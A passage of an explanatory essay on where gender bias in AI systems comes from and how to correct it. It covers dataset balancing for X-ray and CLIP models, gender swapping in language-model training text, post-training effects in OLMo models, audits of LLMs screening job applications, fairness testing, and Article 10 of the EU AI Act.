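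The fault may therefore lie in the NIH test records. Software extracted the diagnoses from doctors' reports, and such software can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding", which records a sick patient as healthy. Weng and colleagues found signs that this collection contains more label errors than CheXpert, but they did not establish that the errors caused the gap. If the errors did cause it, a program trained on perfectly balanced data would still appear biased when tested on these records.

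*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) similarly describes balancing as one of the most reliable standard remedies for X-ray programs, though not a complete one. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network did better on men than on women in all three collections tested, but the gap was smaller in the two with more even numbers of women and men. The gap can also be very small without perfect balance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a program for detecting enlarged hearts had scores for women and men that differed by no more than 0.02 on all four reported measures, although about 59% of the test images were of men.

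### Swapping gender in text

Changing only a person's gender is much easier in text than in photographs. For example, "The mechanic wiped his hands" can become "The mechanic wiped her hands".

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced a family of open language models, reports an unusually well-controlled experiment. Starting from saved copies of four models, the researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21%. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and counted how often each model assigned the more stereotyped one a higher probability.

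The swap reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences, most clearly in the larger models. Only the pronouns differed between the two datasets, so the comparison comes very close to measuring a cause's strength as Northcott defines it, and it shows that gendered words in training text affect a model's stereotypes. The swap would be a crude remedy, because the altered text refers even to men as "she". *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports that training an existing model on swapped sentences alone could overcorrect, making the model associate occupations with the opposite gender. Training from scratch on both the original sentences and the swapped copies changed the associations less but avoided this problem.

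Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model again for every correction they want to test. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used small models trained on about 100 million words. Training one took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older and larger language model. Words for men and boys made up 2.07% of the small models' training text, and words for women and girls 1.03%.

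The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This made the text 59% longer, so they also trained a control model on text in which they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Both models lost some language ability at first. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Repeating the swap experiment with different random starting points gave similar results.

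Deleting toxic sentences from the text also reduced bias significantly, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. Bias fell further when another language model rewrote the text and randomly changed references to gender and race, and the model trained on the new text was also slightly better at language. Counting mentions of women and men would therefore miss some of what makes text a source of bias.

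These results are about stereotyped associations, and the bias score also covered stereotypes unrelated to gender, such as those about race. Trhlik and colleagues note that tests of this kind correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks, and their models were too limited for more demanding tests. So a lower score does not show that a full-sized model would treat women and men more equally when screening job applications.

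Swapping text probably worked better than deleting photographs because a swapped copy keeps the rest of the sentence. If children appear mostly alongside women in the original text, the same children appear alongside men in the copies. This balances every cue in the sentence, including those nobody has labelled, whereas deleting photographs balances only the labelled ones. Swapping still misses clues in neighbouring sentences and gendered words that are not on the list of words to swap.

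### Balancing CLIP's pictures and captions

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested balancing on a much larger scale in *CLIP THE BIAS* (2024). They trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, most on a billion pairs of web images and captions. Their method removed about 10% of the pairs so that women and men appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation.

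They measured two kinds of bias. The first was a model's overall lean towards one gender, which they tested by asking it whether "man" or "woman" better described each of 8,000 general pictures. A picture of a teapot gives no reason to prefer either, so a model that usually chose "man" was treating men as the default. The second was the association between gender and occupation, such as whether "nurse" fitted pictures of women better than pictures of men.

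Balancing the data reduced both the overall lean and the associations. The overall lean depended mostly on the data used last in training, so balanced data in the final tenth had a large effect, and returning to the original data for the final tenth undid much of the benefit. The associations instead changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A company that wants to weaken stereotypes about occupations therefore can't rely on a short correction at the end.

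The associations also remained, though weaker, after a full training run on balanced data. In one test, the researchers showed a newer type of model pictures of a man and a woman and asked which person had a certain occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
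|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points | 23% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points | 12% |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points | 28% |

A gap of 29.9 points means that the model still chose the same gender about 65% of the time.

To deal with hidden cues directly, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had a language model list things that might stand in for gender, such as computers and briefcases, and removed their correlation with gender as well. Compared with balancing without the list, this reduced the overall lean further but made the associations between gender and occupations worse. This is probably because the method could not meet so many requirements at once, so the extra ones weakened its control over occupations.

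Balancing the data at first made the models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions, partly because it removed many picture-caption pairs that showed people. With better-filtered data and the newer type of model, balancing slightly improved both abilities.

### When balancing works

Balancing the training data helps most when a model lacks examples of a group that differs from the others in ways that matter for the task, as women's chest X-rays differ from men's. It helps least when the images don't contain the information the model needs, or when faulty records distort the test.

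It is hard for builders to tell in advance which situation they are in. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes a direct check: compare a model's error on women after training on no women with its error after training only on women. If the error is 0.1 both times, collecting more data on women would not reduce it. In the paper's tests on four collections of images and text, existing explanations did not reliably predict how much a group's share of the data would matter. Builders therefore have to try several mixes of data and measure the results for each gender.

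Gender bias also depends on how easily a model can detect gender. If doctors miss an illness more often in women, a model can copy that difference only if it can tell which patients are women. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), programs can predict sex from chest X-rays with an AUC above 90%, but they do much worse with photographs of the retina. If a model can't tell the sexes apart, the missed diagnoses would make it less accurate for both, but it would not learn to treat women differently.

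### What hidden cues mean for the data view

Hidden cues such as children in kitchens are part of the data, so someone who thinks biased data is the main cause can count them as biased data. On this reading, Wang and colleagues balanced only the labels, and the remaining leakage came from everything they left unbalanced. The experiments with text support this, since swapping a person's gender while keeping the surrounding words reduced stereotypes. LeCun's argument that networks learn about gender from their data also supports this reading.

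Critics can reply that a cause nobody can remove is a poor basis for a remedy. Balancing a photograph collection completely would require accounting for details such as the colour of the grass and the distance of the camera. The failed attempt to balance computers and briefcases shows that even a few extra cues can interfere with balancing. This is a strong objection to the claim that bias in data can be fixed, at least for photographs, but it does little to show that the bias came from somewhere other than the data.

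The critics' point here is also practical, which makes it weaker than the claim that unbiased data is a meaningless idea. One can describe the photograph collection needed, in which every picture of a woman is matched by one of a man in the same place doing the same thing. Image-editing software might one day produce these matching pictures, much as swapping pronouns produces matching sentences. But the software would also have been trained on photographs, and could add stereotypes of its own. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when they had a large language model rewrite toxic sentences instead of deleting them. Bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten sentences added the model's own biases to the training text.

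## How later training changes gender bias in language models

Swapping the pronouns in a language model's pretraining text changes the model's stereotypes, but few people use a model that has had only pretraining. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which often has three stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. It then learns from pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Finally, it attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results.

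Each stage could affect gender bias. Suppose a user asks for a story about an engineer. If most engineers in the example answers are women, the model may learn to make the engineer a woman. If the people comparing answers slightly prefer stories that avoid stereotypes, training on their preferences will also make the model more likely to do so. Even training on mathematics problems might change gender bias, though the people who set the problems aren't thinking about gender.

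Post-training also makes it harder to say what "biased data" means. Most web text existed before anyone planned the model, but developers commission the example answers and preferences from people or other AI models. They also decide what counts as a good answer. If a finished chatbot favours one gender, the cause could be the web text, the commissioned answers and preferences, or the developers' instructions.

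### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points during training, which lets outsiders see when a bias appears. In November 2026, Yahia and colleagues reported testing more than 780 such copies on two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. As in the pronoun-swapping experiment, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, here after adjusting for length. A score of 50% should mean no preference.

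The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, a small model in the OLMo family. Mid-training is a shorter stage that some developers add between pretraining and post-training.

| Point in training | All stereotypes | Gender stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% |
| 7% of the way through pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% |
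| After example answers | 59.1% | 64.7% |
| After preference pairs | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| After checkable tasks | 59.7% | 65.6% |

Most of the rise happened in the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training did not undo it. The gender score rose by 3.4 points during post-training, a difference of only 11 sentence pairs out of 320.

The untrained network in the first row had learned nothing about women or men, yet it scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 56.9% of the gender pairs, probably because the sentences differ in length and spelling. Measured from that baseline, training added about 9 points, not the 15 or so measured from 50%.

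Yahia and colleagues think that models pick up stereotypes while learning which words go together. To test this, they counted how often the key words in each test sentence appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text, and calculated

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here P(u) is how common the word u is, and P(u, v) is how often u appears near v. PMI is 2 if two words appear together four times as often as chance would predict, and −1 if they appear together half as often. If "girl" had a PMI of 2 with "gentle" and −1 with "tough", the difference would be 3 in favour of the stereotyped sentence. After controlling for word frequency and sentence length, these differences were correlated with OLMo 2 1B's preferences by the 2,000th of its 1.9 million pretraining steps. The correlation largely remained after post-training.

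### Twenty-five mixtures of text

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Gender scores ranged from 55.0% to 66.6% on CrowS-Pairs and from 64.3% to 69.8% on StereoSet. The lowest CrowS-Pairs score is about what an untrained network gets, but on StereoSet all 25 models clearly preferred the stereotyped sentences.

Removing Reddit posts from one mixture brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, while the race score moved in opposite directions on the two tests. There was only one model for each mixture, so a small change could be due to chance.

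A second comparison shows how much bias scores can vary by chance. Its ten models learned from the same text, but each started with different random weights and saw the text in a different order. Their CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 4.4 points for gender and by 19.4 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. The range was larger for appearance because the test had only 72 sentence pairs in that category, compared with 320 for gender. In both categories, the highest and lowest models differed by 14 pairs.

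Changing the mixture shifted CrowS-Pairs gender scores about twice as much as these random differences did (a standard deviation of 2.8 points against 1.3), but shifted StereoSet scores hardly more (1.7 against 1.4). The comparison is rough because the two sets of models also differed in size, but choosing between ordinary web collections seems an unreliable way to reduce gender stereotypes. Nobody had balanced these mixtures by gender, so the result does not conflict with the experiments in which swapping pronouns reduced stereotypes.

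### Looking inside the network

A model could keep its stereotypes through post-training but produce them in a different way. To check, Yahia and colleagues added random noise to the network's representation of the person in each sentence, such as "girl", which weakened the preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original values at one place in the network and measured

recovery = (restored preference − weakened preference) / (original preference − weakened preference)

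Before post-training, noise reduced OLMo 2 1B's average preference on gender sentences, measured as a difference in log-probability, from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the word's values in the first layer recovered 70% of the loss before post-training and 69% after. Each version recovered about as much with the other version's values as with its own. Small Qwen and Llama models gave similar results.

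Post-training strengthened the gender preference by 8.1% in OLMo and 2.2% in Qwen, and weakened it by 0.4% in Llama, so it did not meaningfully reduce the stereotypes. The borrowing test was fairly easy to pass, though, because post-training had barely changed the weights. Small changes to the weights can still change a model's output a lot.

### More women, in the same order

In an October 2026 study, Gadhia and colleagues had a copy of OLMo 3 from each training stage write life stories about workers in 15 occupations. Another language model judged whether the worker in each of the 9,600 stories was a woman or a man.

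The study reports its results as odds, the chance of a female character divided by the chance of a male one.

| Version of the model | Odds of a female character, compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference pairs | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds rose at each stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the last two stages may have added nothing. The first increase is the largest and also the hardest to interpret because the prompts changed along with the model, as in Thaler and colleagues' study, so some of it could come from their wording.

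The example answers contain slightly more female words than male ones, and the workers in them are mostly male, but neither fact obviously explains the increase. The relevant pattern may be in a small part of the collection. For example, if the few thousand answers that tell stories about invented people were mostly about women, this could easily go unnoticed in a count of all 2.1 million examples.

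When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. The base model's stories about women had been more varied than its stories about men. Every post-trained version wrote stories about men that were more varied in content than the base model's, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. Stories about women gained only 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage, and later versions showed no significant gain over the base model. This difference in gains largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

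### Why the two studies can both be right

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changes gender bias very little, while Gadhia and colleagues found a large shift. The results can be consistent because the tests detect different things. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds of a woman by 3.14 in every occupation, which is how Gadhia and colleagues' statistical model describes the change. With invented starting figures, the result would be:

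| | Women in the base model's stories | Women after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 4% | 12% |
| Engineers | 20% | 44% |
| Nurses | 90% | 97% |
| Average | 38% | 51% |

Women's average share rises by 13 points, but nurses are still the most likely to be women and mechanics the least. The stereotyped gender is still more likely in all three occupations. A test that checks only whether "the mechanic lost his keys" is more probable than "the mechanic lost her keys" would give the same score before and after.

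StereoSet would be even less likely to detect the shift. The sentences in each pair describe the same person with different traits, so if sentences about girls become more probable in general, both sentences in a pair about a girl do too. The overall gender split in free stories can show the shift but miss stereotypes, because a model could write about women and men equally often and still make nearly every nurse a woman.

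This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies used different models with different post-training data, and neither ran both tests on the same model. The older OLMo models that Thaler and colleagues studied also wrote about more women after post-training, which suggests the shift isn't specific to OLMo 3.

### CVs that differ only in the name

To test how a model treats real applicants, which sentence pairs and stories don't show, researchers borrow a method from labour economics and compare the model's responses to applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 13 models 48,048 such pairs each, based on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Both names in a pair were associated with the same race, but one was a man's and the other a woman's. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting each applicant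 to a telephone interview.

Only the pairs with different answers reveal a gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, an advantage for men of

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92 percentage points

Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap.

Most other recent audits also find an advantage for women. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions, changing details such as pronouns and first names. They looked for details that changed a model's decision but rarely appeared as a reason in its written explanation, so that an employer reading the explanation would be unlikely to notice their effect. Gender had such an effect in five of the seven models, favouring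 women each time by 2.8 to 5.1 points.

*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models to respond to opposing claims about whether men or women make better managers, and all ten leaned towards women. They did so more by rejecting claims in favour of men than by accepting claims in favour of women. The paper also cites an audit by David Rozado in which all 22 models preferred candidates with female names across 70 professions.

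An advantage in hiring doesn't necessarily carry over to pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower salaries for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. An audit that checked only hiring would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which gender these models favour from one that checked only salaries.

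### When the order of the names decides

Some audits find an advantage for men, though the result can depend heavily on how the researchers ask. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website and, for each one, asked six small open models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". They supplied no CVs, and they repeated each test with the names in the opposite order.

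| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Ministral looks extremely biased against women in one column and extremely biased against men in the other, but averaged over both orders, it chose the woman about half the time. It was mostly responding to the position of the names, so an employer who always listed the man and the woman in the same order would have ended up discriminating by gender. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models tend to favour men, but only three of the six did so in the original order and two in the reversed one.

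The models also matched women and men to different kinds of work. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women for half of the jobs. Even then, between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to switch occupations to match the men's distribution. Most models recommended women for jobs with lower advertised pay, about 9% lower for Llama 3.1 and more than 50% lower for Ministral. Llama 3 instead recommended women for better-paid jobs. As in the OLMo 3 stories, the division of work can be stereotyped even when the overall numbers are equal.

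The prompt can change the result without further training. Llama 3.1 recommended the woman for 41% of jobs by default, 11% when prompted to be disagreeable, and over 95% when prompted to be highly open to new experiences. In about 2% of the advertisements, the employer openly asked for a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 complied with 87% of the requests for men and 90% of those for women. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which may make them more likely to follow discriminatory ones.

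*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of job advertisements also affected female candidates' scores when models acted as recruiters. Most of this effect came from the description, not the job title. The effect almost vanished when the models acted for job seekers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese CVs, describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sivakaminathan and Musi. Advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it assessed candidates.

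### Why newer models might favour women

Gao and colleagues suggest that the models first learned to favour men from their pretraining data, and that developers then overcorrected in post-training. In their audit, the models that favoured applicants with names common among Black Americans also tended to favour women, as one would expect if a general effort to avoid discrimination had caused both preferences.

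The evidence for this explanation is still limited. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so post-training can explain why newer models behave differently only if companies changed how they do it. Companies probably also changed their pretraining data over the same years, and the audit included only one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also tested only finished models, so they could not tell at which stage the preference for women appeared.

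A better test would be to give the same CVs to an open model before and after each stage of post-training. If the advantage for women appeared after training on example answers, researchers could swap the genders in those answers and train the model again. If the advantage then moved to men, the genders in the examples must have caused it. If women kept their advantage, the cause would have to be something else, such as a general lesson about avoiding discrimination. The OLMo 3 study comes closest to this test because it followed one model through every stage, but it measured the gender of characters in stories rather than hiring decisions.

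### Whether preference data counts as training data

If post-training caused the shift towards women, people who blame biased data could still claim to be right, since post-training also uses data. Example answers are the clearest case, because a model learns from them by predicting the next word, just as it learned from web pages. In preference pairs, the mark on the better answer is a label, and it is biased if raters mark down stories about assertive women. Such pairs resemble the hiring record in which managers treated qualified women and men differently.

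Training on checkable tasks is harder to classify as data or something else. Developers supply the problems and a program that checks the results, but the model writes the text it learns from. The checking rule is more like an objective than a record. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found that models' bias between countries arises in post-training, not pretraining, and they don't count any post-training as part of "the data".

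If "data" means only text collected from the world, the data view explains the stereotypes that OLMo 2 learned early in pretraining, but not why later training made OLMo 3 write about more women. If "data" also includes example answers and preferences, the data view could explain both, but it would be harder to disprove, because nearly everything that changes a network's weights involves examples of some kind.

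Even this wider version leaves something to design. OLMo's developers trained on preference pairs with a method called direct preference optimization, in which a setting called β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose raters choose a story about a woman over an equally good one about a man in a share p of comparisons. In theory, training then leads to

new odds of a woman = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

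If p is 55%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.1. Real training may stop well before this limit. Still, two companies could use identical preference pairs but different values of β and end up with quite different models.

The wider version is also close to what critics of the data view have long said. Miceli and colleagues argued that annotators often apply their client's ideas instead of their own. Someone paid to compare two chatbot answers may likewise be following a developer's guidelines, so a preference for one gender may reflect company policy. In that case, people who blame the data for the resulting bias and people who blame the developers are describing the same decision. The two explanations differ more for pretraining, where the company chose which web pages to include but did not decide how those pages described nurses.

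## Whether data is the best place to correct gender bias

Knowing where a bias began isn't enough to decide where to correct it. A company that buys a finished chatbot to screen job applications can't retrain it on different data, so it would have to correct the chatbot's gender bias somewhere else, even if biased data caused all of it. In other cases the data is easier to fix than the program, as it was for most engineers in the Columbia experiment.

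### Collecting data on more people

People who think biased data is the main cause want companies to collect data on more kinds of people and to rebalance their existing data. Rebalancing has helped programs that read chest X-rays more than programs that label everyday photographs. Collecting data on more kinds of people avoids throwing data away, but *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on AI ethics, calls this an unsolved problem in practice.

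The essay's main example is a dataset that IBM released in 2018 to help researchers check facial recognition programs for bias. IBM picked a diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs with permissive licences and labelled their features. IBM was sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for processing biometric information, and so were Microsoft and Google, which had used the dataset. IBM withdrew the dataset. Other collections of Flickr photographs stayed online and faced no lawsuits, although they also showed people who had not agreed to take part. Trying to make a fairer dataset had apparently exposed IBM to more legal risk than leaving the problem alone.

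A company can instead ask people for their consent and pay them to contribute photographs, which the essay describes as the best method in general. At a hypothetical 50 cents a picture, a collection as large as LAION-400M would cost $200 million. The pictures may also be less varied than the company hoped. If it specifies only gender, age and ethnicity, most contributors will photograph themselves at home, facing the camera. Asking for varied poses, lighting and backgrounds makes the work much harder, because somebody has to define and label each of these.

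The burden of wider data collection falls mostly on small groups. If one person in a hundred is non-binary, building a dataset with equal numbers of women, men and non-binary people means recruiting non-binary people at about fifty times the rate of women or men. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, similarly warns that organisations seeking representative data may make people from marginalised groups hand over irrelevant personal details to get an essential service.

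Adding more people to a dataset may also be a poor use of money. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven datasets, two of which compared women with men. The researchers removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's examples from the training data, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily a program could guess someone's group from the other columns. They left the test data unchanged. Missing examples led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with columns that revealed the group could do far more harm. A hospital that can afford 1,000 extra examinations might therefore do better to re-examine women already in its records than to recruit new patients.

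### Changing the objective

Researchers who stress design would rather change what the program is trained to minimise. In the hiring example, managers had hired 40 of 50 qualified men and 20 of 50 qualified women, so the program scored them 0.8 and 0.4. An engineer who can't correct the record could train the program to minimise

squared error + λ(m − w)²

where m and w are the scores for qualified men and women, and λ sets how heavily a gap between them counts. The total is smallest when the gap is 10/(25 + λ).

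| λ | Score for qualified men | Score for qualified women | Error against the hiring record | Error against who was qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 21 | 17 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 22.25 | 16.25 |

With λ at 75, qualified women pass the interview threshold of 0.5. The program's scores now match the record less closely, but they are a better guide to who could do the job. The penalty improves the scores only because the record understated women's ability. If the recorded gap had been real, the same penalty would have made the scores worse, so the engineer still has to judge whether the gap is real.

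A correction that treats women and men differently may also be illegal. According to the essay on AI ethics, American courts could reject many methods in the research literature, such as separate thresholds for each group, because the Supreme Court increasingly objects to classifying people by protected traits, even to undo past discrimination. The rulings the essay discusses concern race in university admissions, so they don't settle how a court would rule on gender in hiring software.

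### Testing each group separately

A company needs to know whether a correction worked, whatever it corrected, and advocates of the design view want it to report results for each group. The usual method is to compare one number with a fixed limit. Under the four-fifths rule, for example, an auditor flags a program that approves one group at less than 80% of another group's rate.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that using a fixed cutoff for groups of any size gives false alarms for small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Suppose a program gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval, and an auditor flags any group with an approval rate below 40%. A group of ten will fall below 40% by chance about 17% of the time, so an auditor who checks ten such groups has an 85% chance of flagging at least one. The same rule would pass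 a program that approved 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show the smallest gap the available data could reveal.

Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. A program might give women more credit than men for volunteering and less for management experience, so that the differences cancel out on average. Ferrara describes detecting this by training a second program to predict each person's gender from how much each fact about them counted in the decision. If it predicts better than chance, the original program is treating women and men differently.

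A company that has to report only one measure can pick whichever makes its program look fair, which *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) calls "fairness hacking". Many companies also lack the information to test for fairness at all. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* reports that company lawyers usually advise against collecting sensitive details about customers. What people report about themselves is often incomplete, and a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may become legally liable. Still, testing is usually the cheaper place to start because it needs far fewer labelled examples than retraining does.

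### Documentation and refusal

Critics who think no dataset is neutral want dataset creators to document their choices. The best-known proposal is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, the creators explain why they made the dataset, who is in it, how those people were recorded and labelled, whether they consented, and which uses to avoid.

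A datasheet can stop someone from choosing the wrong remedy, although it doesn't change any record. An engineer who read in the hiring record's datasheet that "hired" means a manager's decision, not a measure of ability, would know that adding more women's applications wouldn't help. Most documentation schemes rely on written descriptions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes adding measurements, such as how accurately a program can predict people's gender from the other columns.

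Documentation leaves the decisions with whoever builds the system. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a study for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses (2021) argue that the people affected should be able to demand audits and seek redress. They also want governments to ban some systems, including those that reproduce the idea that biology determines who people are. Programs that guess gender from faces are an obvious candidate for a ban, and no dataset can fully correct them.

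Refusing to build a system is a good remedy when nobody needs the decision, just as nobody needs a billboard to detect a passer-by's gender. It is a weaker remedy when a person will make the decision anyway. If the firm in the hiring example scraps its program, the managers who hired qualified women at half the men's rate will make the choice again.

### Whether correcting a pretrained model carries over

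Correcting a language model once, before thousands of companies adapt it, would cost much less than having each company correct its own version. But the correction has to last through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested this on four tasks, including predicting occupation from a short biography. The researchers first trained a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that reduced bias. They then gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned it without further bias correction. They report that the approach was effective, so at least some of the benefit carried over.

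Ryan Steed and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). In two classification tasks, reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining differences between groups. Simple changes to how often words appeared together in that data didn't help much either, so what the model learned in pretraining still mattered. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also favours correcting bias at the later stage.

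The two results may differ because the 2020 study trained its model against bias in actual tasks, while Steed's team reduced stereotypes inside the model. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found that measures of stereotypes inside word embeddings did not reliably correlate with bias in the programs built on them. If the two kinds of bias are only loosely related, reducing one may barely affect the other.

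Steed's result partly supports the data view, because it still suggests correcting data. But the data to correct is the few thousand examples a company chose for its own task, not the billions of words somebody else collected. Those examples are also much easier to inspect.

All these experiments used models that companies adapted by fine-tuning. Many companies now adapt a chatbot only by writing instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged, so an earlier correction should be more likely to last. It could still fail in use, because changing the prompt can greatly alter how often a model recommends women.

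### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written part of the data view into law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and Article 10 covers the data that companies use to train and test them. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires this data to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

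Because of that last phrase, the law doesn't require a perfect dataset, which nobody could supply. In its summary on the same page, the Commission leaves the phrase out and says that datasets must be "free of errors", though it adds that the summary isn't legally binding.

"Sufficiently representative" does not specify the reference distribution, although under the article, data should have statistical properties suited to the people on whom a company intends to use the system. For a recruitment tool, those people could be current applicants or everyone qualified to apply, and the two groups may contain very different shares of women.

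Removing errors would not fix the hiring record either, since it correctly lists whom the managers hired. Other parts of Article 10 are more useful here. Companies must state their assumptions about what the data is meant to measure, which is close to what a datasheet does. They must also look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its future input, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce them. For example, a platform's output would affect its future input if it learned from clicks on job advertisements it had shown mostly to men.

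A company may need sensitive information about people to find such biases. A new Article 4a lets it use "special categories" of personal data when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must protect the information, keep other parties from accessing it and delete it after correcting the bias. Read literally, these conditions could make it hard for an outside auditor to check the work or repeat the test later.

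EU data protection law does not count gender as a special category, so a company can usually compare women with men without this permission. Comparing Black women with white women would require it, because ethnic origin is a special category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to makers of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to allow such processing of special category data only where strictly necessary, and the final text includes that limit.

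The same amendment postponed Article 10 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Permission to use sensitive data under Article 4a |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10, for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

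As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 10 yet. A recruitment tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can stay on sale to private employers without complying, unless its maker significantly changes the design.

### Whether the Act treats discrimination as a fault in datasets

Balayn and Gürses made the main criticism of this approach before the Act existed. They found that EU policy documents wrongly suggested that a system built on a "debiased" dataset would not discriminate. They also objected that such rules let the companies selling AI decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it.

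The final Act avoids the cruder version of this mistake. Recital 67, part of the Act's official explanation, says that bias can be present in datasets or arise when people put a system to use. Other articles require companies to manage risks to fundamental rights, arrange human oversight and monitor systems after sale. Instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where appropriate, how well it works for specific groups, which is close to the testing the design view calls for. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

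These duties only partly cover gender bias in hiring. The assessment before use is compulsory mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so most private employers don't have to do one. The complaint about companies' discretion also still applies, because the Act doesn't define "bias", as Meding points out, or say which measure of fairness to use. Technical standards may narrow that choice, but the delay in writing them is one reason for the postponement.

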